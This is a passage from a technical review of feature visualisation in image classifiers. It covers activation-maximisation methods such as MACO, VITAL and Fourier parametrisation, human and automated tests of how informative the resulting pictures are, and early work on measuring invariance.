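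They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. The one they used most blurred the picture every four steps and did little else. They used it to make pictures for units in every layer. These pictures showed edges and corners in the early layers, and wheels, eyes and faces in the later ones.

Choosing settings by eye works for the gorilla unit because people know what a gorilla looks like. It is riskier for a hidden unit, because nobody knows what the picture should look like, and the settings that give the most familiar picture may not give the most accurate one. Blurring also removes real edges with the noise, so the picture for a unit that detects fine fur could show a smooth brown patch.

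But a weak prior makes it easier to tell where any structure came from. Some of the beetles in these pictures were more than 100 pixels long, with their parts in a sensible arrangement. Blurring can't arrange legs around a body, so the arrangement must have come from the classifier. This is good evidence that classifiers learn more than local clues such as a jaguar's spots.

Similar penalties are still used. *SALVE* (2025) describes making pictures of sparse autoencoder features with a penalty on large pixel values, another on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), and random changes to the picture at each step.

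### A generator trained on photographs

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these simple operations with a second neural network, a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations of a layer in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its pictures had to match the original photographs, produce similar activations in another network, and be classified as real by a third network trained to distinguish them from real photographs.

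The search changes the code y and leaves both networks as they are:

y* = argmax h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

G(y) is the picture the generator makes from the code y, and h is the activation of the unit under study. The gradient runs from the unit back through the picture to the code. The search also keeps each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce. Every candidate is therefore a picture the generator can make, and the results looked almost like photographs.

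One argument in the same paper for using synthetic pictures is that if the lawn mower unit's picture contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. That argument works for a search with a weak prior, but this generator had also learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers often stand on grass, so the grass might have come from the generator rather than the unit.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the generator controlled the result. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and 1,000 categories of altered ones. For the first classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details.

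So the generator doesn't force every picture to look normal. This is a strong result for such large alterations, but it only shows that a unit can override the generator when the unit was trained on something very different. If the background doesn't affect a unit's activation, the generator will still draw a natural one. A viewer therefore can't tell from the finished picture which details the unit required.

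The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly, so its pictures for face units understated how well those units responded to faces. Nguyen and colleagues also got worse pictures for GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's. Anyone comparing the networks by these pictures might have concluded that ResNet had learned less clear categories, although it was very accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable the picture was.

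### Waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues wanted clear pictures without a generator, so they represented each picture as a sum of waves (its Fourier transform) and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels during the search.

This affects the search because natural photographs contain much more of the broad waves than of the fine ones. The method stores a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a fixed factor w, which is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. The wave's strength in the picture is c = wz. If the activation rises at a rate g as c increases, it rises at a rate wg as z increases. A step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes z by ηwg, and c by

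ηw²g

If w is 1 for a broad wave and 1/50 for a fine one, the same gradient changes the fine wave 2,500 times less. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently points towards them, but broad shapes form much earlier. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

This changes the path the search takes but leaves the peaks of the activation where they were. Because the search stops long before it reaches a peak, the path still affects the result. Olah and colleagues were not sure whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

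They combined the waves with random transformations. Before each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The picture had to keep the unit active despite these changes. Stripes one pixel wide can't do that, because a shift of one pixel puts every light stripe where a dark one was, whereas it hardly changes a broad shape.

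The transformations remove a lot of noise, but they also make the search favour pictures that still excite the unit after small shifts and rotations. If a unit responds only to thin stripes in one exact position, the search will end at something broader that excites the unit less. The resulting picture therefore isn't evidence that the unit tolerates such changes.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

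The wave method gave clear pictures for GoogLeNet but worked badly on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them. They made ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and measured the average strength of each wave. The fine waves were much stronger than in real photographs, a problem that older networks such as VGG had not shown.

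Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave and searches only over its phase φ, which determines where the crests fall. It sets each strength r, called the magnitude, to its average over ImageNet photographs. The idea of searching only over phases comes from experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from the phases. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm of the picture, because the squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes. MACO needs only two random transformations, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the picture on average.

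To compare methods, Fel and colleagues showed the pictures to six other classifiers. When the pictures were made for a version of ResNet, these classifiers chose the intended category 82% to 97% of the time with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% with the wave method. A picture that depends on a quirk of one network shouldn't work on six others, so this is reasonable evidence that MACO's pictures contain real features of the categories.

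Fel and colleagues also removed parts of MACO one at a time, using a vision transformer called FlexiViT. The average class score rose from 5.05 to 8.18 without the crops, and to 11.7 without the crops or the noise, but the pictures moved further from real photographs of their categories. Activation maximisation is defined as finding the picture with the highest score, so by that definition the noisier pictures were better.

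A well-chosen prior can make a picture more natural and the response stronger at the same time. With all its transformations, the wave method reached a class score of only 3.22, and its pictures were also less natural than MACO's.

MACO's prior still rules out the best input for some units. A unit that detects a grating responds most to an image with nearly all its strength in one wave, and MACO can't produce that image because it gives every wave the share of strength it usually has in natural photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledged that an informative picture may need to depart from those shares, especially if the unit has learned something spurious.

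### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for a picture whose activations throughout the network resemble those of real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. To visualise a category, they use 50 random training photographs from that category as the reference set. For a hidden unit, they use the 50 photograph patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

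In a convolutional network, a channel is one detector applied at every position, so each picture gives a list of activations per channel. VITAL compares these lists in three steps:

1. Sort the list for each reference photograph from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
2. Sort the list for the synthetic picture, and pair its lowest value with the lowest in the average list, its second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
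3. Change the pixels to reduce the average squared difference between the paired values.

Suppose a channel with four positions detects eyes. The synthetic picture gives 9, 1, 8 and 7, while the average sorted list for real photographs is 0, 1, 2 and 9. Matched by rank, 9 is paired with 9, 8 with 2, 7 with 1, and 1 with 0, so the loss is (0 + 36 + 36 + 1)/4, or 18.25. Reducing the loss keeps one eye and fades out the other two. Activation maximisation does not penalise the extra eyes if the unit responds to all three, which is why its pictures so often repeat the same motif.

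VITAL sums this loss over several layers, five in most experiments. Early layers contribute colours and textures, and later ones contribute shapes. Sorting discards positions, so the loss does not directly specify where a feature such as an eye should go. Görgün and colleagues found that VITAL had trouble with complicated arrangements, such as that of an ambulance, and distorted the local structure of a Persian cat.

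For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this estimate by dividing the unit's activation among the units below, layer by layer. Without this weighting, if an ear detector's reference patches often contained grass, the visualisation would show grass too.

### How VITAL compared with earlier methods

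Görgün and colleagues made pictures for ImageNet categories in several networks, including ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and two large vision transformers. They checked how often the network being visualised assigned the pictures to their intended categories, and how often CLIP did.

| Correct category (%) | Same network, MACO | Same network, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, real photographs |
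|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The wave method did worse than MACO in all these comparisons. DeepInversion, an earlier method that maximises the class score and matches some statistics of real activations, reached 100% on ResNet50 itself but only 29.9% with CLIP.

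CLIP's results are more informative because VITAL did not use CLIP to make the pictures, and they show that VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. The size of the lead is less certain. MACO maximises the class score, so it should do better than 29% on the network it was applied to, and Fel and colleagues had reported over 80% on six other networks for a different version of ResNet. Görgün and colleagues also found that MACO's result on ResNet50 fell to 2.1% when they made larger pictures. MACO evidently depends a lot on its settings, which may explain some of VITAL's lead.

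For 90 hidden units in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic pictures with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A VITAL picture activated the unit more strongly than one of these photographs about 56% of the time, compared with about 26% for a MACO picture. This is some of the best evidence that VITAL's pictures activate the units they are supposed to describe.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a three-part study with 58 people. In the first part, participants saw the name of a category and rated pictures of it from 1 to 5. In the second, they rated how well pictures of a hidden unit matched crops of photographs that strongly activated it. VITAL received far more ratings of 4 and 5 than the other methods in both parts. In the third, participants described a picture in their own words without knowing the category, and a language model measured how close the description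 was to the category's name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

The third part is convincing evidence that people can recognise VITAL's pictures. The second part favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its pictures from the same kind of crops that participants used to judge them. Participants were not asked in any of the three parts to predict what a unit would do.

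In a smaller study, 42 people used the pictures to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. For hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the wave method. For category units, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the wave method. The study covered only four category units and nine hidden units. If each person gave one answer per method for the category units, VITAL's lead over MACO on those units is three answers out of 42. Görgün and colleagues gave no result for people who saw no pictures, so these figures don't show how much the pictures helped. Independent groups have tested this for other methods.

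### What a VITAL picture depends on

The loss in VITAL's standard version for categories compares activations in earlier layers and does not use the category's own unit. The category affects the search only through the choice of reference photographs. If someone swapped the weights of the tiger unit and the candle unit, activation maximisation would produce a candle for the tiger unit, but VITAL would still produce a tiger, because people had labelled the reference photographs "tiger".

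The pictures depend heavily on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the category to the reference set for ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, although the network was unchanged. ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of them correctly, so the unit's own response did not reveal how much the pictures had changed.

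Görgün and colleagues also tried using relevance for categories. For the mushroom category "agaric", the standard picture showed a whole mushroom. With relevance, the stem disappeared, leaving the cap and the colour associated with its spores. If the relevance estimates are right, the classifier makes little use of the stem. They described this as a trade-off between a picture that people understand and one that is faithful to the classifier's reasoning, and they left relevance out for categories.

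### Hidden layers and vision transformers

In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi applied activation maximisation to hidden layers of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In each layer, the transformer has a list of numbers for every image patch. Zhu and Cangelosi combined the numbers at one position in the list across all patches and treated the result as a channel. Their search used waves and random transformations, much like Olah and colleagues' method, and ran for 1,000 steps.

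In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the pictures showed edges in the early layers, honeycombs and grids in the middle layers, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes near the top. The transformer's first two layers gave fine dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were more complex and covered the whole picture. Its category pictures were vaguer than those of the convolutional networks.

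Several studies had visualised hidden layers before Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 study. Yosinski and colleagues covered every layer of their network in 2015, Olah and colleagues published pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues showed hidden channels from four blocks of FlexiViT. Zhu and Cangelosi thought most earlier studies had stayed at the output layer, and presented their work as an extension beyond it. Their study adds a side-by-side view of different network designs using one method.

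Zhu and Cangelosi compared the pictures by eye and attributed the transformer's vaguer pictures to how it shares information between patches, and possibly to its size. But Fel and colleagues had already found that the wave method gives transformers too much fine detail, so the vagueness may come from the search and not from what the units detect. Repeating the comparison with MACO would help separate these explanations.

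### Different pictures with the same activation

Olah and colleagues placed all these methods on a scale from a search with no prior to real photographs. A search with no prior depends only on the network but produces noise. Real photographs are easy to recognise but contain many things that merely occur alongside whatever the unit detects. A stronger prior makes a picture more like a photograph, which makes it easier to recognise but also adds more of these accompanying things.

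Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this scale into a formula. They look for a whole distribution of pictures that stays as close as possible to natural photographs while reaching a chosen average activation. The answer is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how common a picture is in nature, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 1% of natural pictures give an activation of 5 and the rest give 0. With β = 0, the samples are ordinary pictures, and 1% of them excite the unit. With β = 1, the share is 60%, and with β = 2 it is 99.6%. Like the clamped sampling of 2009, this takes into account how common each picture is, but it works for any network that has a gradient.

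In practice, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of p(x). The model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, and they push each step in the direction that raises the activation. They tested the method on 100 learned features from DINOv3, a network trained without labels, and adjusted MACO to reach about the same activation (16.5, against 16.2 for their method). Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

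A picture can be much clearer and still excite a feature just as strongly. But the raters judged whether the pictures had a clear theme, and nobody knew whether that theme was the right one.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the theme can easily be wrong. They held one feature's activation roughly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7, while pushing the pictures more and more strongly towards a fixed text description, and the content of the pictures changed considerably. Pictures of quite different things can therefore activate a feature about equally, and what a viewer sees in them may come from whatever else guided the search.

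## Testing whether the visualisations inform people (2021 to 2026)

For eleven years after Erhan and colleagues published their pictures of hidden units in 2009, researchers mostly judged such pictures by eye and did not test whether people could use them to predict a unit's response. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first experiment on how well people can predict activations in hidden layers.

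### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested channels in GoogLeNet, treating each channel as one unit and averaging its activation over the whole picture. In each trial, participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced very low activation. They were also shown two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

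The reference pictures were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic pictures made with Olah and colleagues' wave method. In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no references. So the synthetic pictures informed people, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

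In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. The synthetic score was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is clear. Borowski and colleagues also tried showing one reference picture instead of nine, and leaving out the pictures that produce low activation. Photographs did better in every arrangement. With a single strongly activating picture, for example, people scored 73% when it was a photograph and about 65% when it was synthetic.

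Neither a lack of expertise nor the choice of units explained the weak result. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants scored only slightly higher on units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially easy to interpret than on random ones, and that difference could be chance.

A more serious objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to know how a network treats natural images, so that is what a test should measure. The reply is reasonable, but participants can still choose correctly without identifying the feature a unit detects, if they know what usually appears alongside it. For example, if a unit detects wheels, its top photographs mostly show cars, and a participant who decides that it detects cars, or roads, will still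 choose a photograph of a car over one of a cat.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, closed this gap by showing participants two copies of the same photograph, which strongly activated a unit. Each copy had a different square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who thought that the wheel unit detected cars would have no good way to choose between a copy with the car's wheels covered and one with its roof covered.

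The 323 participants, recruited online, each worked with one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic pictures
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic pictures
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important square
- no references

People shown synthetic pictures were right 67% of the time (68% in the paper's abstract). The groups shown other references scored 66% or 67%, and the group shown none scored 60%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

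People can beat 50% without references because networks often respond to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy that hides less of this object was right about 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the gain from having an explanation "explanation utility". The utility of synthetic pictures was about 30 percentage points when people chose between two different photographs, but only 7 when they had to work out which part of a photograph mattered.

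Photographs also lost their advantage over synthetic pictures in this task, as one would expect if part of that advantage had come from things that accompany a feature. But the synthetic pictures did no better than the photographs, although researchers had recommended them because they are supposed to isolate the cause of a response.

The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points more than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. The task's design may explain some of them, since a square of fixed size often covers only part of a feature, and people did better when the two squares had very different effects. Scores also varied a lot between units. Görgün and colleagues' participants later did much better with the same kind of synthetic picture in a similar task, so scores probably depend heavily on which units and photographs the researchers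 choose.

### Larger and newer models

These experiments used GoogLeNet, a 2014 network for which Olah and colleagues had tuned their method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

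No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine networks, although the networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic pictures for every network tested with both. The researchers had adjusted the search for synthetic pictures for each unit until the pictures activated it at least as strongly as the best photograph did, so weak activation does not explain the difference. They made no synthetic pictures for vision transformers because they found no method they trusted.

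Synthetic pictures were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that noise patterns are part of the problem. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic pictures for the network trained to resist such changes.

The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the test photographs less extreme. They had been using the most extreme ones in ImageNet, but for two networks they switched to photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation, which only about one photograph in a hundred exceeds. People's scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues counted a unit as firing at about this level of activation, so people who had seen a unit's best synthetic pictures could hardly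 recognise an image that only just makes it fire.

### Guessing by elimination

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of task in 2026. A participant can answer correctly by learning what a unit does not respond to. If all nine low-activation pictures show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice, and a participant can reject it without knowing what the unit detects.

To measure this, they replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer's score was therefore 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50.

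So the task can't reliably rank networks whose scores are this close. It still supports the finding that photographs help more than synthetic pictures, because Borowski and colleagues got the same result when they left out the low-activation pictures, which participants could have used to answer by elimination.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. In one, people were asked to click where a feature responds. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the places where the feature responded. The median match ranged from 0.253 to 0.274 across the six networks, whereas a description of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19. The two tasks together produced 13,400 usable responses from 377 people.

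People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68, but located those features least accurately. This is a good reason to distrust ratings of how clear a feature seems. Such ratings are still common. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether features were interpretable.

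### A test without people

Experiments with people are slow. In a small 2026 study by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants needed 25 minutes on average for two features. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set E of reference pictures. E₊ and E₋ are the strongly and weakly activating references, and q₊ and q₋ are the right and wrong choices. The evidence for the right choice is

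D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

and the probability of choosing correctly is sigmoid(D/0.16). (The printed formula multiplies by 0.16, but then no unit could score above about 0.65, and the paper reports averages up to 0.99.) The score for a unit is the average over 20 such choices.

Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then D is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the probability is 0.92.

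The score predicts human results well. Its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80 across single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows, and 0.98 across network averages. The researchers also used the score to predict results in advance. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and tested them with 236 new people. As predicted, the high-scoring units were easier than random ones, and the low-scoring units were harder.

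However, the score also copies the flaw that Colin and colleagues found. Rearranging the terms gives

D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The second bracket, the evidence from elimination, contributes 0.15 in the example. If the strong references were useless and the first bracket were zero, the score would still be 0.72. A high correlation with people's answers doesn't rule this out, because people can also answer by elimination.

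Subject to that caution, the score allowed a much larger comparison of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The averages differed mainly because some networks had more units with very low scores. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

Across their six networks, Colin and colleagues found correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy of −0.48 to −0.60, about the same as across the 835 networks. They concluded that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated, but six networks are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero, so the two studies don't really conflict.

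The same pattern appeared within one network during training. The average score of a ResNet-50 jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training pictures and then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colour, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. The network scored above chance even before training, probably because many of its units already responded to colour. Carloni (2025) also found in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis on medical images, that accuracy can rise while pictures made by activation maximisation become harder to interpret.

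### Different paths through the network

A synthetic picture may be hard to use because the network processes it differently from a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GoogLeNet's category units, because it is known what each is supposed to detect. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in the layers below as photographs of cats do.

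For each layer, they calculated how closely the ranking of the units' activations agreed between two pictures. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same category, for pairs from different categories, and for photographs paired with the synthetic picture of their category. If these average correlations are a, b and c, the result is

(c − b)/(a − b)

The score is 1 if the synthetic picture resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than pictures from other categories do. For example, if photographs of a category have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, 0.2 with pictures from other categories, and 0.23 with the synthetic picture, the score is 0.1.

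The result stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to the synthetic cat.

The mismatch in the early layers is weak evidence against the pictures, because a pencil drawing of a cat would probably also activate different colour and texture units from a photograph, and people would still learn something from it. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the early layers may differ but argue that layers responding to parts of objects should agree. The mismatch in those layers is harder to dismiss. The agreement near the top is less reassuring than it looks, since the search that produces the pictures maximises the activation of a unit there.

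The test covers one method and one network. VITAL would probably do better because it matches the activations of real photographs in several layers. For the same reason, a good result would be only weak evidence that its pictures explain a unit.

One likely cause of the mismatch is that the search pushes units well beyond their usual range, which Berkes and Wiskott had warned about in 2006. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a search on a model that predicts human brain activity, which produced a picture that drove the model's face area roughly four times as hard as a portrait photograph did. A response to faces is expected in that area, but one that strong reveals little about how the model responds to an ordinary face.

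Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misrepresent its normal behaviour, so outside auditors should not rely on them.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a perfect search could achieve. Suppose that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, and that a person knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and what those activations are. The person must predict the activation f(x) for a new input x. Always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes gives an error of at most

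(f_max − f_min)/2

They proved that no rule for reading the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error if all the person knows is that the unit belongs to a neural network, even one trained in the usual way. The person can't even be sure whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

For example, one unit could compute x¹⁰ and another 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰, where x is the brightness of a single pixel. Both outputs always increase with brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. At mid-grey, the first unit gives about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Their best and worst inputs are identical, so a viewer can't tell the units apart from the pictures.

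Of the kinds of function in their main results, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input allow exact prediction. A function that changes slowly enough allows a rough prediction. Even a weighted sum of two pixels does not allow exact prediction. The sums 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their maximum when both pixels are white, but give 0.9 and 0.1 when only the first is white.

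The failure for weighted sums depends on how Geirhos and colleagues limited the input. With the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used, the input with the highest activation is proportional to the weights, and the highest and lowest activations then determine the size of the weights and the bias, so a person could work out the whole function. Curved functions, such as the two with a single pixel, remain ambiguous under either limit, so the broader conclusion still holds.

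This result shows that any reader of the pictures would fail on some pair of units, but it doesn't show that such pairs are common in trained networks. People in the experiments did predict activations better than chance, at least for extreme photographs. But the drop at the 99th percentile, which also occurred with photographs, suggests that the problem arises in practice as well. Nine top photographs also show only one end of a unit's range.

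### Hypotheses and combined evidence

Defenders of visualisation generally claim only that a picture helps explain a unit. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualisation would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. They and others study a network as they would a natural object, using pictures to suggest what a unit might detect and further experiments to test the suggestion. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

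The forced-choice experiments don't test this defence directly. A synthetic picture could be worse than nine photographs on average and still be useful if it occasionally suggests something the photographs don't show, such as a unit that responds to a watermark. Carloni used activation maximisation to look for possible biases in image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, although the basic method was not good enough for medical images. A direct test would have to measure how many correct hypotheses people form with and without the synthetic pictures, and how long they spend on wrong ones.

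Another reply is that people should look at synthetic pictures and photographs together. The 2021 experiment with covered photographs tested this directly, and people who saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures did no better than people who saw only one kind. But the experiment used only one mixture and one network, and scores were low overall, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

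Researchers still often show synthetic pictures alongside photographs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses both to study directions in a network's activations that researchers have trained to represent concepts such as cars and cats. It describes the synthetic pictures as sometimes hard to interpret but consistent with the photographs. Colin and colleagues also showed participants in their 2026 study both kinds of picture, along with maps of where the feature responded. They didn't test these separately, so we can't tell from the participants' scores whether the synthetic pictures helped.

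## Measuring invariance in image classifiers (2013 to 2026)

Someone can predict which photographs activate a unit without knowing which changes to those photographs would barely affect its response. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this invariance in small networks in 2009, and from 2013 researchers began to measure it in large image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the units of a classifier much like AlexNet, then tested how its layers responded to shifted, resized and rotated photographs.

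### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus did not search for new pictures. They took the nine photographs that most activated a detector and traced each activation back to the pixels that had caused it. To do this, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and worked down through the network, repeating three steps for each layer:

1. Undo the pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the method records where in the block it was and puts the value back there.
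2. Set negative values to zero, as the network's rectifiers do.
3. Run the layer's filters in reverse, so that each activation adds a copy of its filter to the layer below, scaled by its strength.

The result looks like a piece of the photograph with the parts that mattered most standing out. For one fifth-layer detector, the projections all showed grass in the background, though the nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common. Second-layer detectors responded to corners and coloured edges, third-layer ones to textures such as mesh, and fifth-layer ones to whole objects in many poses.

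Zeiler and Fergus took the variety among the nine projections to show the detector's invariance. This method can reveal invariance to changes that nobody thought to test, but only if the photographs contain those changes. Some of the realistic detail in the projections comes from the photograph, because the recorded positions come from it.

As a check, they slid a grey square across a photograph and measured the activation of the fifth-layer detector that had responded most strongly to it when uncovered. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the part shown in the projection. This confirms that the projections show the part of the photograph the detector responds to, but not that every detail in them matters.

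The projections also revealed a design fault in AlexNet. Its first layer applies its filters only at every fourth pixel, and this coarse sampling produced false patterns, called aliasing, in the second-layer pictures. Zeiler and Fergus changed the step to two pixels and used smaller filters, which also made the classifier more accurate.

### Shifting, scaling and rotating five photographs

To test invariance, Zeiler and Fergus shifted five photographs vertically, resized them and rotated them by increasing amounts. They recorded all the activations in layers 1 and 7 as feature vectors, and plotted the distance between the vectors for the original and changed photographs. They also plotted the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

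Small changes to the image moved the layer 1 vector a long way. They had less effect in layer 7, where the distance the vector moved grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift or the change of scale. The probability of the correct label was stable under shifting and resizing but generally not under rotation. The exception was an entertainment centre, which has rotational symmetry. The network was trained on crops from different positions in each photograph but not on rotated copies, which may explain the difference.

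These results fit the idea that invariance grows with depth, but five photographs and two layers are weak evidence. The distances in the two layers are also not on a common scale. If all the activations in layer 7 were half as large, the distances would halve without the layer becoming any more invariant. Dividing each layer's distances by the typical distance between unrelated photographs in that layer would have solved this.

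### Reconstructing a picture from a layer's activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, looked for invariances without choosing in advance which image changes to test. They held a layer's activations fixed and searched for different pictures that produce them. Any differences between these pictures are changes that the layer is invariant to.

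Let Φ(x) be the list of activations that a picture x produces in a layer, and Φ₀ the list for a particular photograph. The search starts from noise and minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

The first term measures how far the activations are from the target. R₁ penalises extreme pixel values, and R₂ (total variation) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this to 100 photographs and a close copy of AlexNet, counting each filtering, rectifying, pooling and normalising step as a separate stage. Reconstructions from the first few of the 20 stages were almost identical to the original photographs. They grew blurrier through the convolutional stages but stayed faithful. In the last stages, which no longer have a spatial layout, the search produced similar parts in new arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, it produced several copies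 of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

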